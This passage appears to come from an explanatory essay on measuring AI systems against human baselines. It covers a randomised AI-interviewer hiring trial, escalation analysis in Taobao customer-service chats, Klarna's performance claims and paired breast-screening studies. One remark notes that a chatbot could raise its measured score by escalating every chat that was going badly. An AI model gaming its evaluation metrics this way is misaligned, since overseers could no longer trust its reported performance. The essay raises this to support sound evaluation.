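*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind in hiring, which compared AI and human interviewers at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, screened out the ineligible ones and randomised the remaining 67,056. It assigned 40,103 applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let 13,396 choose between the two. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, and decided whether to make an offer.

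| Share of all applicants assigned | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

The offer rate was 12% higher with the AI, a difference of between about 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points by a standard calculation. The AI would therefore pass a non-inferiority test on offers at any margin. These figures include everyone the company assigned to each group, even applicants who never finished an interview, so the AI's result isn't inflated by leaving out its failures. About 7% of its interviews had technical problems, and another 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI.

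An offer is not clearly a success, though, because the recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted and may have judged other interviewers' work more generously than their own. Making offers more freely would also raise the numbers of people who started and stayed. But if recruiters had merely lowered their standards, a smaller share of the offers should have led to lasting jobs. Instead, 55.6% of offers in the AI group led to a job that lasted a month, compared with 53.1% in the human group. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

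The experiment is strong evidence that the AI gathers information at least as well as recruiters do in short, structured interviews for these jobs. It did not test whether an AI could make the hiring decisions. The result also does not apply to every kind of phone call, since Jabarian and Henkel cite a debt-collection experiment in which AI callers did worse than humans.

### Measuring selection with the choice group

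Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. Comparing those who picked the AI with those assigned to it shows the effect of selection, because both groups had the same interviewer but only one group had chosen it. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) planned this comparison, and the matching one for human interviewers, in *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, which they registered before the experiment.

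They used the standardised test to measure the differences. Applicants who chose the AI scored 3.14 out of 6 in language and 47.5 out of 100 in analytical skills, while those who chose a human scored 3.37 and 49.8. A firm that simply let applicants choose would therefore have given its AI slightly weaker candidates. The differences from the randomly assigned groups were smaller:

| Comparison | Language (1–6) | Analytical (0–100) |
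|---|---|---|
| Chose AI, minus assigned to AI | −0.04 | −1.18 |
| The same, after adjusting for recorded features | −0.01 | −0.69 |
| Chose human, minus assigned to human | +0.10 | +0.60 |
| The same, after adjusting for recorded features | +0.04 | −0.09 |

The unadjusted rows measure the selection, and the adjusted rows show how much of it would remain after an analyst corrected for things like the application site and the job posting. Little remains, and only the −0.69 is even weakly distinguishable from zero. But most of the applicants assigned to the AI would presumably have chosen it anyway, which shrinks the differences in the top two rows. Also, only about a quarter of the choice group took the test, and a test score is not the same as success in the job.

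A design with a choice group can also estimate the human baseline for the cases customers would send to the AI. Suppose the example service sends one random group of 10,000 customers to humans and lets another 10,000 choose between a human and the AI. Humans succeed on 9,000 cases in the first group. In the second, 2,800 customers choose a human, and humans succeed on 2,210 of their cases. The first group should contain about the same number of people who would have chosen a human, with about the same results. That leaves about 6,790 human successes among the other 7,200 customers in the first group, a success rate of about 94.3%.

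The subtraction doesn't require knowing why the customers chose as they did, but it assumes that having a choice doesn't itself change the result. This assumption might not hold for PSG's walk-in applicants, because recruiters knew which of them had chosen their interviewer.

### Objections to random routing

**Cost.** The 5% holdout adds 360 cases to the 2,800 that staff already handle, or 13% more work. The added expense can be small. Jabarian and Henkel's rough estimates for a low-wage market are $2.48 for a human interview and $1.30 for an AI one, so having humans do the 360 interviews would cost about $425 more than using AI. In a high-wage market, at $6.37 per human interview, it would cost about $1,800 more. A greater worry is that the extra work may make staff slower or more careless, so the holdout would understate how well they normally do.

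**Fairness to the person held out.** Random assignment may make one customer wait an hour for a human while others get an answer from the AI at once. The usual defence, borrowed from medical trials, is that nobody yet knows which option is better, so the organisation is not knowingly putting anyone at a disadvantage. PSG's recruiters were in a similar position. When Jabarian and Henkel surveyed them after the experiment, 36% expected AI interviews to lead to fewer offers, 15% expected more, and 49% expected no difference.

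This defence works well for AI-kept cases. In the example, the 360 held-out customers benefit, with about 12 more successes than the AI would have achieved. The defence is much weaker for escalated cases, because the service escalates a case when it predicts that a human will do better. Leaving some of these cases with the AI needs a stronger justification, such as low stakes or an easy way for the customer to reach a human.

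The defence also stops applying once the results show a clear difference. Once the interval runs from −6.0 to −1.0, the service knows that its staff do better, and it has to decide whether the AI's speed and lower cost justify the worse results. It should set a stopping rule in advance, because checking an ordinary 95% interval every week gives an unacceptable AI many chances to pass by luck. Choe and colleagues describe *confidence sequences*, which are wider intervals designed to remain valid however often the evaluator checks them.

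Letting people choose, instead of assigning them at random, can hurt some of them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built with data from the same experiment. In the model, applicants gain from having a choice if the firm ignores what they chose, but weaker applicants end up worse off than under random assignment if the firm treats the choice as information about them.

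**Blinding.** In a drug trial, patients and doctors can be kept from knowing who got the placebo, but customers can usually tell whether they are dealing with a human. PSG's voice agent also told callers at the start of each call that it was an AI. Satisfaction ratings may therefore reflect customers' opinions of AI as well as how it handled their case. Staff might also take extra care over cases they know are part of a test. A service can avoid much of this bias by putting held-out cases into the ordinary queue without a label, and by using outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether the customer had to come back.

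## Cases that pass from AI to a human partway: evidence from customer service

Random holdouts are simplest when cases are routed before the AI or a human starts on them. In customer service, the decision to escalate often comes after the AI and the customer have exchanged several messages, and it depends partly on how well the AI has done. A chatbot that makes more mistakes frustrates more customers, so it hands more of them to staff. Grouping chats by whether the AI escalated them therefore partly groups them by the AI's mistakes.

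Suppose a service randomly assigns 1,000 chats to start with an AI and another 1,000 to go straight to humans.

| | Chats | Settled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI starts and finishes | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| AI starts, human finishes | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| All chats the AI started | 1,000 | 870 | 87% |
| Human handles the whole chat | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

If an analyst drops the 400 escalated chats, the AI scores 95% and the humans score 92%. This comparison favors the AI because the humans' score still includes the kind of chats that the AI would have escalated. An AI could raise its score just by escalating every chat that was going badly.

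Counting the 400 chats as human chats is even worse. The humans would then have settled 1,220 of 1,400 chats, or 87%, and the AI's lead would grow to 8 points. Many customers in the 400 chats had already explained their problem and lost patience before a human joined. If staff could have settled 85% of these chats from the start but only 75% after the AI's attempt, the AI caused the 10-point drop.

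### Charging the outcome to the first handler

The remedy, as with a random holdout, is to count every chat towards whoever handled it first, which medical researchers call an *intention-to-treat* analysis. In the example, the AI gets 87% and the humans 92%, so starting with the AI lowers the result by 5 points. The minutes a worker spends on an escalated chat likewise count towards the AI's time.

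The 5 points measure the combined performance of the AI, the escalation rule and the people who take over. A weak AI that escalates quickly can score almost as well as humans, for the same reason that whole-service comparisons dilute an AI's shortfall.

### How humans would have done on the same chats

A manager may still want to know whether the AI did as well as humans on the chats it finished alone. The human group also contains chats the AI would have finished alone, but nobody can tell which ones, because the AI never handled them.

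It helps to imagine that every chat belongs to one of two types before it starts: those the AI would finish if it got them, and those it would escalate. Statisticians call such groups *principal strata*. A chat's type doesn't depend on who actually handles it, so random assignment gives both groups about the same mix. About 600 of the humans' 1,000 chats are therefore ones the AI would have finished, and about 400 are ones it would have escalated. Write a for the humans' success rate on the 600 and b for their rate on the 400. Then

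$$600a + 400b = 920.$$

One equation can't determine both a and b, but neither rate can exceed 100%. If b is 100%, a is 86.7%, and if a is 100%, b is 80%. The AI's 95% on the chats it finished is therefore somewhere between 8.3 points better and 5 points worse than humans would have done. On the escalated chats, starting with the AI lowered the rate by between 5 and 25 points. So the experiment shows that starting with the AI did harm on the escalated chats, but not whether the AI was worse than humans on the chats it finished.

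Humans plausibly do at least as well on the chats the AI would finish as on those it would escalate. If so, a must be at least 92%, and the AI can be at most 3 points better than humans on the chats it finishes. The analyst found this same 3-point lead by dropping the escalated chats, so under this assumption the careless comparison gives the best possible result for the AI.

The service could also run its escalation software on the transcripts of the human-handled chats. This might work for alarms triggered by the customer's request, but it wouldn't work well for those triggered by frustration, since the customer was reacting to a human's replies rather than the AI's.

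### The Taobao experiment

The trial on Taobao shows how to attribute outcomes to the first handler in a real service. During the first two weeks of August 2024, 647 workers handled all their chats themselves. From 15 to 31 August, Alibaba gave the AI to 302 randomly chosen workers, while the other 345 continued without it.

Alibaba labelled chats as AI-eligible in both groups, so Wang and colleagues could compare eligible chats with and without the AI, including those that ended with a human. They measured how each worker's results changed between the two periods and compared the changes in the two groups. The 95% intervals below are based on their published standard errors.

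| | AI-eligible chats (5.8%) | All other chats (94.2%) | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −15% | −2% | −3% |
| Repeat contact within 7 days, in points | +2.3 (−0.6 to +5.2) | +0.2 (−0.6 to +1.0) | +0.3 (−0.5 to +1.1) |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | −0.412 (−0.64 to −0.19) | +0.091 (+0.03 to +0.16) | +0.055 (−0.01 to +0.12) |

The one in seventeen customers whose chats were eligible were clearly less satisfied when the AI started the chat. The overall average rating didn't change significantly, because ratings rose slightly on the chats the AI wasn't involved in, which were much more numerous. Wang and colleagues attribute this rise to workers having more attention to give. Weighting the two effects by their shares of chats gives about +0.06, close to the overall estimate. "No change in service quality" is therefore a fair description of the average, but not of what customers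 with eligible chats experienced.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that the AI does not materially affect whether customers get their problem solved, because the change in repeat contacts was not statistically significant. The data for eligible chats don't support this conclusion. The AI would fail a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin, because the interval for this change includes a rise of 5 points. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by worker and hour instead of worker and day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. The evidence leans towards the AI being slightly worse at solving problems, though the effect could be very small.

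The interval for eligible chats is wide partly because Alibaba randomised workers instead of chats. Its treated workers had 11,507 eligible chats during the trial and its untreated workers had 15,962. If Alibaba had randomised that many chats individually, the interval would have been about 1.2 points on either side of the estimate instead of 2.9. But randomising workers allowed Wang and colleagues to detect the improvement in the other chats.

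These counts also come to about 38 eligible chats per treated worker and 46 per control worker. Fewer shifts among treated workers could explain some of this difference. But if some eligible chats were missing from the treated group for a reason connected with the AI, the two sets of chats would not be fully comparable.

### Results by type of escalation

Wang and colleagues then looked at what happened after each type of escalation. They paired 11,069 of the 11,507 AI-started chats with similar chats from the control group. The pairs were similar in the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, which a language model had scored.

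| What happened to the AI-started chat | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 3,874 (35.0%) | −48% | −0.6 points | −0.858 |
| Software escalated it because the request was beyond the AI | 4,879 (44.1%) | +21% | +0.4 points | −0.007 |
| Software escalated it because the customer showed frustration or doubt | 954 (8.6%) | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
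| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 (12.3%) | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.524 |

The changes in duration given here differ from the published percentages because Wang and colleagues read changes in the logarithm of duration directly as percentages, which is approximately right only for small changes. The 64.6% reduction they report for chats the AI finished alone is actually a reduction of about 48%.

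At face value, the AI finished simple chats quickly but left customers less satisfied. Staff rescued chats that the AI couldn't handle, though this took extra time. They did badly with customers who were already frustrated.

This breakdown is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison. A control chat has no escalation type, because the AI never handled it. The matching can only find a control customer whose chat started in a similar way, and the start of a chat is a poor predictor of who will become frustrated. On a five-point scale of negative feeling, the first messages averaged 1.73 in chats that later set off the frustration alarm, 1.66 in chats that the AI finished alone, and 1.84 in chats that the software escalated because the request was beyond the AI.

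The 954 frustrated customers probably included more people who would have been hard to please, whoever answered them, than their matched partners did. Suppose the partners rated their human workers 3.5 on average, and the frustrated customers would have rated a human 3.0. Then selection bias would account for 0.5 of the 0.928-point drop, and the AI would have caused only the other 0.428.

For the chats that the AI finished alone, the bias probably runs the other way, in the AI's favor. These customers asked for nothing beyond the AI's abilities and did not become annoyed enough to set off an alarm. Some of their matched partners would have done one or the other if the AI had handled their chats. Humans would therefore probably have done better on these chats than they did on the matched ones. The 95% interval for repeat contacts runs from −2.4 to +1.2 points, so the AI would pass a test with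 a 3-point margin, but it may pass because its customers were easier.

The matched results agree with the randomised ones on average. Weighting the four rating changes by their shares of chats gives −0.45, compared with −0.412 in the experiment. This is reassuring about the total but not about the individual types, because a bias against the AI in one type can cancel a bias in its favour in another.

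Wang and colleagues think staff failed with frustrated customers partly because they tried less hard. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after a frustration alarm, compared with 10.0 after the AI had reached its limits, and a language model rated them as less proactive. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu describes this as learned helplessness, because workers know how hard it is to win back an angry customer. But frustration alarms tended to come late in a chat, when there may have been less left to say.

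The suggestion that workers should step in earlier has a similar weakness. Chats where they stepped in unprompted had fewer repeat contacts, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Workers also chose those chats themselves and may have picked ones they could resolve. Alibaba could test the idea by randomly sending half of the chats that show early signs of frustration to a human immediately and leaving the other half with the AI until they reach the usual alarm threshold.

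### What "resolved", repeat contacts and ratings measure

Companies often count a chat as resolved if the AI didn't escalate it. This includes chats where the customer gave up and closed the window, so a company can raise its "resolution rate" by making it harder to reach a human. Wang and colleagues count this way when they describe the 35.0% of chats without escalation as "resolved entirely" by the AI. Across all the chats in their study, 43% of customers came back about the same problem within seven days. If that rate also applied to the 3,874 chats the AI finished alone, about 1,670 of those customers came back, and the AI settled only about 20% of the chats it started.

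The figures Andersen reports for the bank Lunar show how much escalated chats can affect the service's overall ratings. If 80% of sessions end without escalation and 70% of those get the top rating, then 56% of all sessions end with the AI and get the top rating. The share of all sessions that get the top rating could be anywhere from 56% to 76%, depending on how customers rated the escalated 20%. If 65% of sessions got the top rating when humans answered everything, the new service would match that only if at least 45% of the escalated sessions also got the top rating.

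Repeat contact is a better measure because it means the same thing for the AI and for humans, and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But some customers come back only to ask whether a refund has gone through, which may explain part of the 43%. Others give up with their problem unsolved, and a bad chatbot could even reduce repeat contacts by driving customers away. Customers who believe a wrong answer may not come back either. The high base rate also increases the number of chats needed. A test with a 3-point margin needs about 4,270 chats per group when 43% of customers come back in both groups, compared with 984 when both handlers succeed on 94% of cases.

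Ratings record how customers felt, but only 17% of the chats in the Taobao study had one. A low response rate is a serious problem if the AI changes who responds. Suppose, among 1,000 customers, 800 are happy and would give a 5, and 200 are unhappy and would give a 1, whoever handles their chat. If 15% of each group rate their chats with a human, the human's average is 4.2. If the AI doubles the response rate of unhappy customers to 30% and leaves that of happy customers at 15%, the AI's average is 3.67. The AI's average is 0.53 points lower even though it made nobody less happy, and the overall response rate rises only from 15% to 18%.

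Wang and colleagues found similar response rates in the treated and control groups across all chats, but eligible chats were such a small share of the total that a change among them would barely affect the overall rate. Their matched samples suggest that frustrated customers respond more often. Among the pairs for frustration alarms, 23% of chats had a rating, compared with 16% among the pairs for chats the AI finished alone. If the control customers responded at the usual 17%, about 30% of the frustrated customers left a rating. Some of the measured drop in satisfaction on eligible chats, though probably not all of it, could therefore come from differences in which customers left ratings.

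### Klarna's claims

The best-known claim that a customer service AI matches humans comes from the Swedish payments company Klarna. In a press release on 27 February 2024, it announced that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats (Klarna, 2024). Klarna said the assistant was "on par with human agents" in customer satisfaction and more accurate, "leading to a 25% drop in repeat inquiries". It also said customers finished in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before. Fortune (2024) reported that the chatbot apparently made fewer errors than human agents.

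These figures don't show that, because customers could still choose a live agent, as Chain Store Age reported at the launch, so the AI probably got the simpler problems. In the example service with 10,000 cases, selection gives the AI a failure rate 56% lower than the humans' even though it is worse on both easy and hard cases. Selection alone could easily produce a 25% difference in repeat inquiries between Klarna's AI and its staff. If Klarna meant that repeat inquiries fell by 25% across the whole service after the launch, the figure would be stronger evidence, but Klarna did not specify in its press release which comparison it used.

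If the AI did get easier cases, equal satisfaction scores would suggest that it was worse than humans on the same cases. The time saving also depends on which chats are counted. In the Taobao experiment, the chats that the AI finished alone took about half as long as similar chats handled by humans. But starting with the AI made eligible chats only 15% shorter overall, because the chats it passed to humans took longer.

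In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, appeared to back away from the company's plan to cut costs with AI. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) quotes him as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna had also outsourced more of its work during the same years, so although many people took his remark as an admission that the AI had failed, we can't tell from it how much of the decline came from the AI and how much from cheaper human service.

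A week later, he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the company was giving the AI more work. Klarna was hiring people for "higher-end" conversations that it had previously outsourced, while the AI was taking on harder questions, such as why Klarna had turned a customer down for a service. The company said that the AI matched human agents on satisfaction, had 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and took 2 minutes instead of 11. These were the same figures as in February 2024, even though the AI and the humans were both handling different cases by then. Klarna may have measured again and found no difference, or it may have repeated the old figures.

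In that month's earnings report, Klarna made a potentially more useful claim, that satisfaction had stayed steady after it introduced the AI while the cost of customer service fell from $0.32 to $0.19 per transaction in two years (CX Dive, 2025). If the satisfaction figure covers all customers, including those who ended up with a human, it avoids the problem of comparing different cases. It could still reflect other changes over those two years, such as new products or a different mix of customers.

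In September, Siemiatkowski was still describing a correction, telling Reuters that Klarna had "over indexed" on cutting costs with AI (*Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025). Klarna added human staff, but its own figures indicate that it did not reduce the AI's workload. The company said in 2024 that the AI did the work of 700 full-time agents, and CXM (2025) reported in November 2025 that the number had risen to 853. These figures conflict with the Tuck article, which goes further than Siemiatkowski and says that Klarna scaled down its AI system.

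By February 2026, Klarna was planning to widen the difference between the cases handled by AI and those handled by humans. Siemiatkowski described a service in which the AI answers easy questions and human contact becomes a "VIP experience", partly provided by enthusiastic customers whom Klarna recruits as agents. CX Dive quotes him saying that satisfaction with these agents is "through the roof". Their satisfaction ratings can't serve as a human baseline for the AI, because the new agents may differ from Klarna's earlier staff and also handle different conversations. Klarna's results announcement for the second quarter of 2026 gives the cost of customer service and operations ($58 million, up from $51 million a year earlier) but doesn't compare the quality of AI and human service.

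## Having AI and humans handle the same cases

A random holdout removes selection bias by giving the AI and humans two groups of cases that are alike on average. Having both handle the same cases, which statisticians call a *paired design*, also removes it, because neither can get easier cases than the other.

Having AI and humans handle the same cases only works if the second handler can start from the same point as the first. Two radiologists can read the same X-ray, and two people can answer copies of the same email, but a phone call can't be repeated for a second handler. Each case also yields two answers but normally only one outcome, because the patient or customer receives only one of the answers.

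### Silent runs and repeated work

In a *silent run*, the AI processes cases in the background while humans handle them, and nobody acts on its answers. This is cheap, because the human work happens anyway, but it only shows how the AI does on the humans' cases. To judge the AI on its own cases, humans have to redo a random sample of them without seeing the AI's answers, and the service has to pay for that work. In the example service with 10,000 cases, the two comparisons would give very different results:

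| Extra work | Cases compared | AI | Humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI silently handles escalated cases | 2,800 | 65.0% | 78.9% | −13.9 points |
| Humans redo AI-kept cases | 7,200, or a random sample | 90.8% | 94.3% | −3.5 points |

Before launch, while humans still handle every case, a service can run both the AI and the routing rule in the background and record which cases the rule would have left to the AI. This gives it human results on those cases at almost no extra cost. After launch, it stops getting these results, and the old ones go out of date as the cases and the staff change.

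Silent runs also uncover technical problems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography software on 115,973 past examinations from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). With 39 months of follow-up, the software caught 54.1% of cancers and the first radiologist caught 43.7%. But a silent run on 9,266 new cases showed that the data had shifted and the software's threshold for flagging an examination needed recalibrating.

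The analyst has to account for every case the AI did not process. In the Scottish study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an IT error kept the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of the total, from reaching the AI. The error probably did little harm to the comparison, because radiologists found cancer at almost the same rate in these women as in the others. The software also rejected 1,260 examinations under its exclusion rules. These examinations may differ from the rest, and a clinic using the AI would still need humans to read them.

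### Blind grading

A reply redone for comparison is never sent to the customer, so it has no outcome to measure. Instead, a third person can grade the AI's reply and the human's, without labels and in random order, against criteria fixed in advance. Graders can often recognise AI writing by its length or tone even without labels, so the evaluator can ask them to guess who wrote each reply. If they are right much more than half the time, the grading wasn't blind.

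She can also test whether knowing the source changes the grades. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women that already carried marks from either the AI or a human reader. The radiologists knew the source of the marks for only half of the cases. A chat service could likewise tell its graders the source of only half of the cases they grade.

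### The paired calculation

Suppose another service has humans redo 1,000 randomly chosen AI-kept cases:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 890 | 40 |
| AI wrong | 50 | 20 |

The AI is right on 93.0% of the cases and the humans on 94.0%. Only the 90 cases where one was right and the other wrong affect the difference. Write b for the 40 that only the AI got right, c for the 50 that only the human got right, and n for all 1,000. The difference and its 95% interval are

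$$d=\frac{b-c}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad d\pm1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

This gives a difference of −1.0 point, with an interval from about −2.9 to +0.9, so the AI passes a test with a 3-point margin. If the AI and the humans had each handled a different 1,000 cases with the same success rates, the interval would have run from about −3.2 to +1.2, and the AI would have failed. Both designs involve 2,000 pieces of work. The paired interval is narrower because a hard case tends to lower both results, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared effect.

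Pairing helps more when the AI and humans tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose both truly succeed on 94% of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, a test with a 3-point margin and 80% power needs about 984 pairs, the same as the number of cases per group in an unpaired test. It needs about 785 pairs if exactly one of them is right on 9% of cases, and about 350 if that happens on 4%.

The AI in the example was also somewhat lucky to pass. If its true shortfall is 1 point, it had only about a 56% chance of passing with 1,000 pairs.

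Medical studies often analyse pairs with McNemar's test, which checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. Counts of 40 and 50 do not (p is about 0.3). But this is another "no significant difference" result, so the evaluator still needs the interval and a margin.

Pairing doesn't necessarily save human work compared with a random holdout. Suppose staff redo 360 of the cases the AI kept in the original example, and only the AI is right on 3.0% of such cases and only the human on 6.5%. The paired interval would run from about −6.7 to −0.3 points. A holdout of 360 cases gave a narrower interval, −6.0 to −1.0, because it also used the AI's results on the other 6,840 cases. An analyst can roughly match the holdout's precision by comparing the 360 human results with the AI's success rate on all 7,200 cases. The better reason to redo cases is that it doesn't change the service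 customers get.

### ScreenTrustCAD

The largest advantage of pairing comes when the important cases are rare, as in cancer screening. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report the full results of ScreenTrustCAD, which included 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit read every examination without seeing each other's assessments. If any of the three flagged something, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. The 269 cancers they found were distributed as follows:

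| Who flagged the examination | Cancers |
|---|---|
| AI and at least one radiologist | 227 |
| Only the AI | 19 |
| Only one or both radiologists | 23 |

Two radiologists found 250 cancers, and the AI alone found 246. One radiologist plus the AI, the trial's main comparison, found 261, which is 1.04 times as many as two radiologists (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09). The margin allowed a 15% relative reduction, so replacing one radiologist with the AI was clearly non-inferior.

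The AI alone also passed, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04, but only because of the pairing. If the counts of 246 and 250 had come from two separate groups of 55,581 women, the interval would have been about 0.83 to 1.17, and the AI would have failed even with twice as many women taking part.

The 15% margin is generous. Dembrower and colleagues chose it because an earlier study had found that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. The programme already tolerates that much variation among radiologists, but that doesn't show how many missed cancers are acceptable. Here, a 15% reduction would mean about 37 fewer cancers detected. The choice of margin didn't affect the result, since both strategies would also have passed with a 10% margin.

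The radiologists who decided on recalls could see the AI's results during their discussion. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the AI look worse than it was. When only the AI had flagged an examination, the radiologists knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious, and may have dismissed the flag too readily. With the AI as the only reader, recalls would have fallen by 47%, from 1,629 to 861.

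Researchers also could not use this design to compare interval cancers, the main outcome in the MASAI trial. Each woman went through one combined screening, so nobody can tell which interval cancers would have occurred under either strategy alone. Randomising women to separate groups takes many more participants, but it lets researchers measure what happens afterwards under each strategy.

### When the two make different mistakes

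Totals don't show whether AI and humans make errors on the same cases. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which AI software and two radiologists read examinations from 15,356 women in Germany. Their readings led to 115 cancer diagnoses. The AI had flagged 102 of these and the radiologists 105. Only the AI had flagged 10 of the cancers, and only the radiologists had flagged 13.

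All nine invasive cancers that only the AI caught were of a type that usually grows slowly. Four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, a more aggressive type. An average radiologist working alone would have found about 10 of the study's 12 triple-negative cancers, compared with the AI's 8. Those numbers are far too small to show that the AI is worse at finding aggressive cancers, but the possibility is a reason an evaluator should examine the cases where the AI and radiologists disagree as well as count them. She can give more weight to mistakes that do more harm, provided she fixes the weights in advance.

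The result also depends on the human baseline. The AI found more cancers than the average single radiologist, who found 88, but three fewer than two radiologists together. The paired interval against two radiologists runs from about 11 points worse to 6 points better, so the study could not show non-inferiority with a 5-point margin, for example.

### Having radiologists read what the AI cleared

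In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI read every examination. A clinic that wants the AI to clear only some examinations needs to know how humans would do on the ones it clears. The Spanish AITIC trial, summarised in OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, tested this by putting 31,301 women through both an AI strategy and a standard one. Under the AI strategy, software cleared 19,917 low-risk examinations by itself, and two radiologists read the other 11,384 with its help. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read all 31,301 without AI, so no examination relied on the AI alone.

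The AI strategy found 228 cancers and the standard strategy found 198. The AI strategy was non-inferior on cancer detection, with a 5% relative margin, and was also better than the standard strategy. It failed to show non-inferiority on recalls, which rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women.

On the examinations the AI kept, however, the radiologists found 11 cancers and the AI found none, because it had labelled all of these examinations normal. The overall gain came from the examinations that radiologists read with the AI's help. A programme could therefore keep that help and still have humans read the low-risk examinations, if it considers finding 11 more cancers worth nearly 40,000 extra readings and some more false alarms.

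AITIC also helps assess whether MASAI's radiologists missed cancers because they knew the scores. They found only 0.2 cancers per 1,000 low-scoring examinations, but might have looked less carefully at them. Nine of AITIC's 11 cancers appeared in tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The other two came from roughly 10,800 low-risk ordinary mammograms, which is also about 0.2 per 1,000, and AITIC's radiologists read these without scores. Two cancers are too few to be conclusive, but this result gives no sign that MASAI's radiologists overlooked many.

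A cheaper option is to simulate the routing rule on old examinations that humans have already read. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how Verboom and colleagues did this with 41,469 Dutch examinations. Their AI estimated the probability of cancer and how uncertain that probability was. The simulation used the AI's decision alone when the uncertainty was low, and the two radiologists' original decision otherwise. The researchers chose the thresholds on half the data and tested them on the other half.

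The AI was certain about 38% of examinations and decided those, while the rest kept their original human decisions. This mixed strategy would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and recalled almost the same share of women. The whole difference came from the examinations the AI decided, where it caught 85.4% of cancers and two radiologists caught 88.9%. This gap could easily be chance, because the test half contained only about 180 cancers in total.

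Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result from the AI. Dense tissue also makes tumours harder for radiologists to see, so the AI probably left them examinations that are difficult for anyone. Comparing the AI's accuracy on the examinations it was certain about with the radiologists' accuracy on the rest would therefore reintroduce selection bias. Another weakness of the simulation is that nobody followed up women whom only the AI would have recalled.

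### The alternative annotator test

Some tasks have no biopsy or other independent answer. A company may want a language model to label whether replies are polite, for example, when people's judgment is the only standard. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose checking whether the model agrees with a group of human annotators about as well as its own members do. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the model labels them too. The test then works as follows:

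1. Set one annotator aside, say Anna.
2. For each item, calculate what share of the other annotators chose the model's label, and what share chose Anna's.
3. Calculate ρ(model), the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as Anna does, and ρ(Anna), the share on which she matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count for both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ(model) is greater than ρ(Anna) − ε, where ε is the margin.
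5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Anna has to be set aside because her own label would otherwise count in her favour. Suppose the model matches the others better on 10 of 100 items, Anna matches them better on 14, and the two tie on 76. Then ρ(model) is 0.86 and ρ(Anna) is 0.90. The model wins against Anna with an ε of 0.2, where the test statistic is (0.04 − 0.2)/0.049 = −3.3, but not with an ε of 0.1, where it is −1.2.

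The choice of ε therefore matters a great deal. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. They recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts are more expensive and more reliable. These values reflect both the savings from using a model and the acceptable loss of quality, so a company that cares mainly about quality should choose a smaller ε and label more items.

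A poor choice of annotators can also make the test easier to pass. If the annotators barely agree with each other, a weak model may match them as well as they match one another. For this reason, Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to publish how much the annotators agree.

The original test requires the same annotators to label all the items, which rules out much crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The method repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and measures whether agreement falls. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%. In simulations with 200 items, 98% of models that were more accurate than the humans passed the test, compared with fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

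Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. Choosing the best prompt for each raised this to 95, though trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Results varied greatly by task, so a pass on one kind of labelling is little evidence about another. The researchers recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When agreement was below 0.1, even a model that answered at random sometimes passed.

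### Where paired comparisons go wrong

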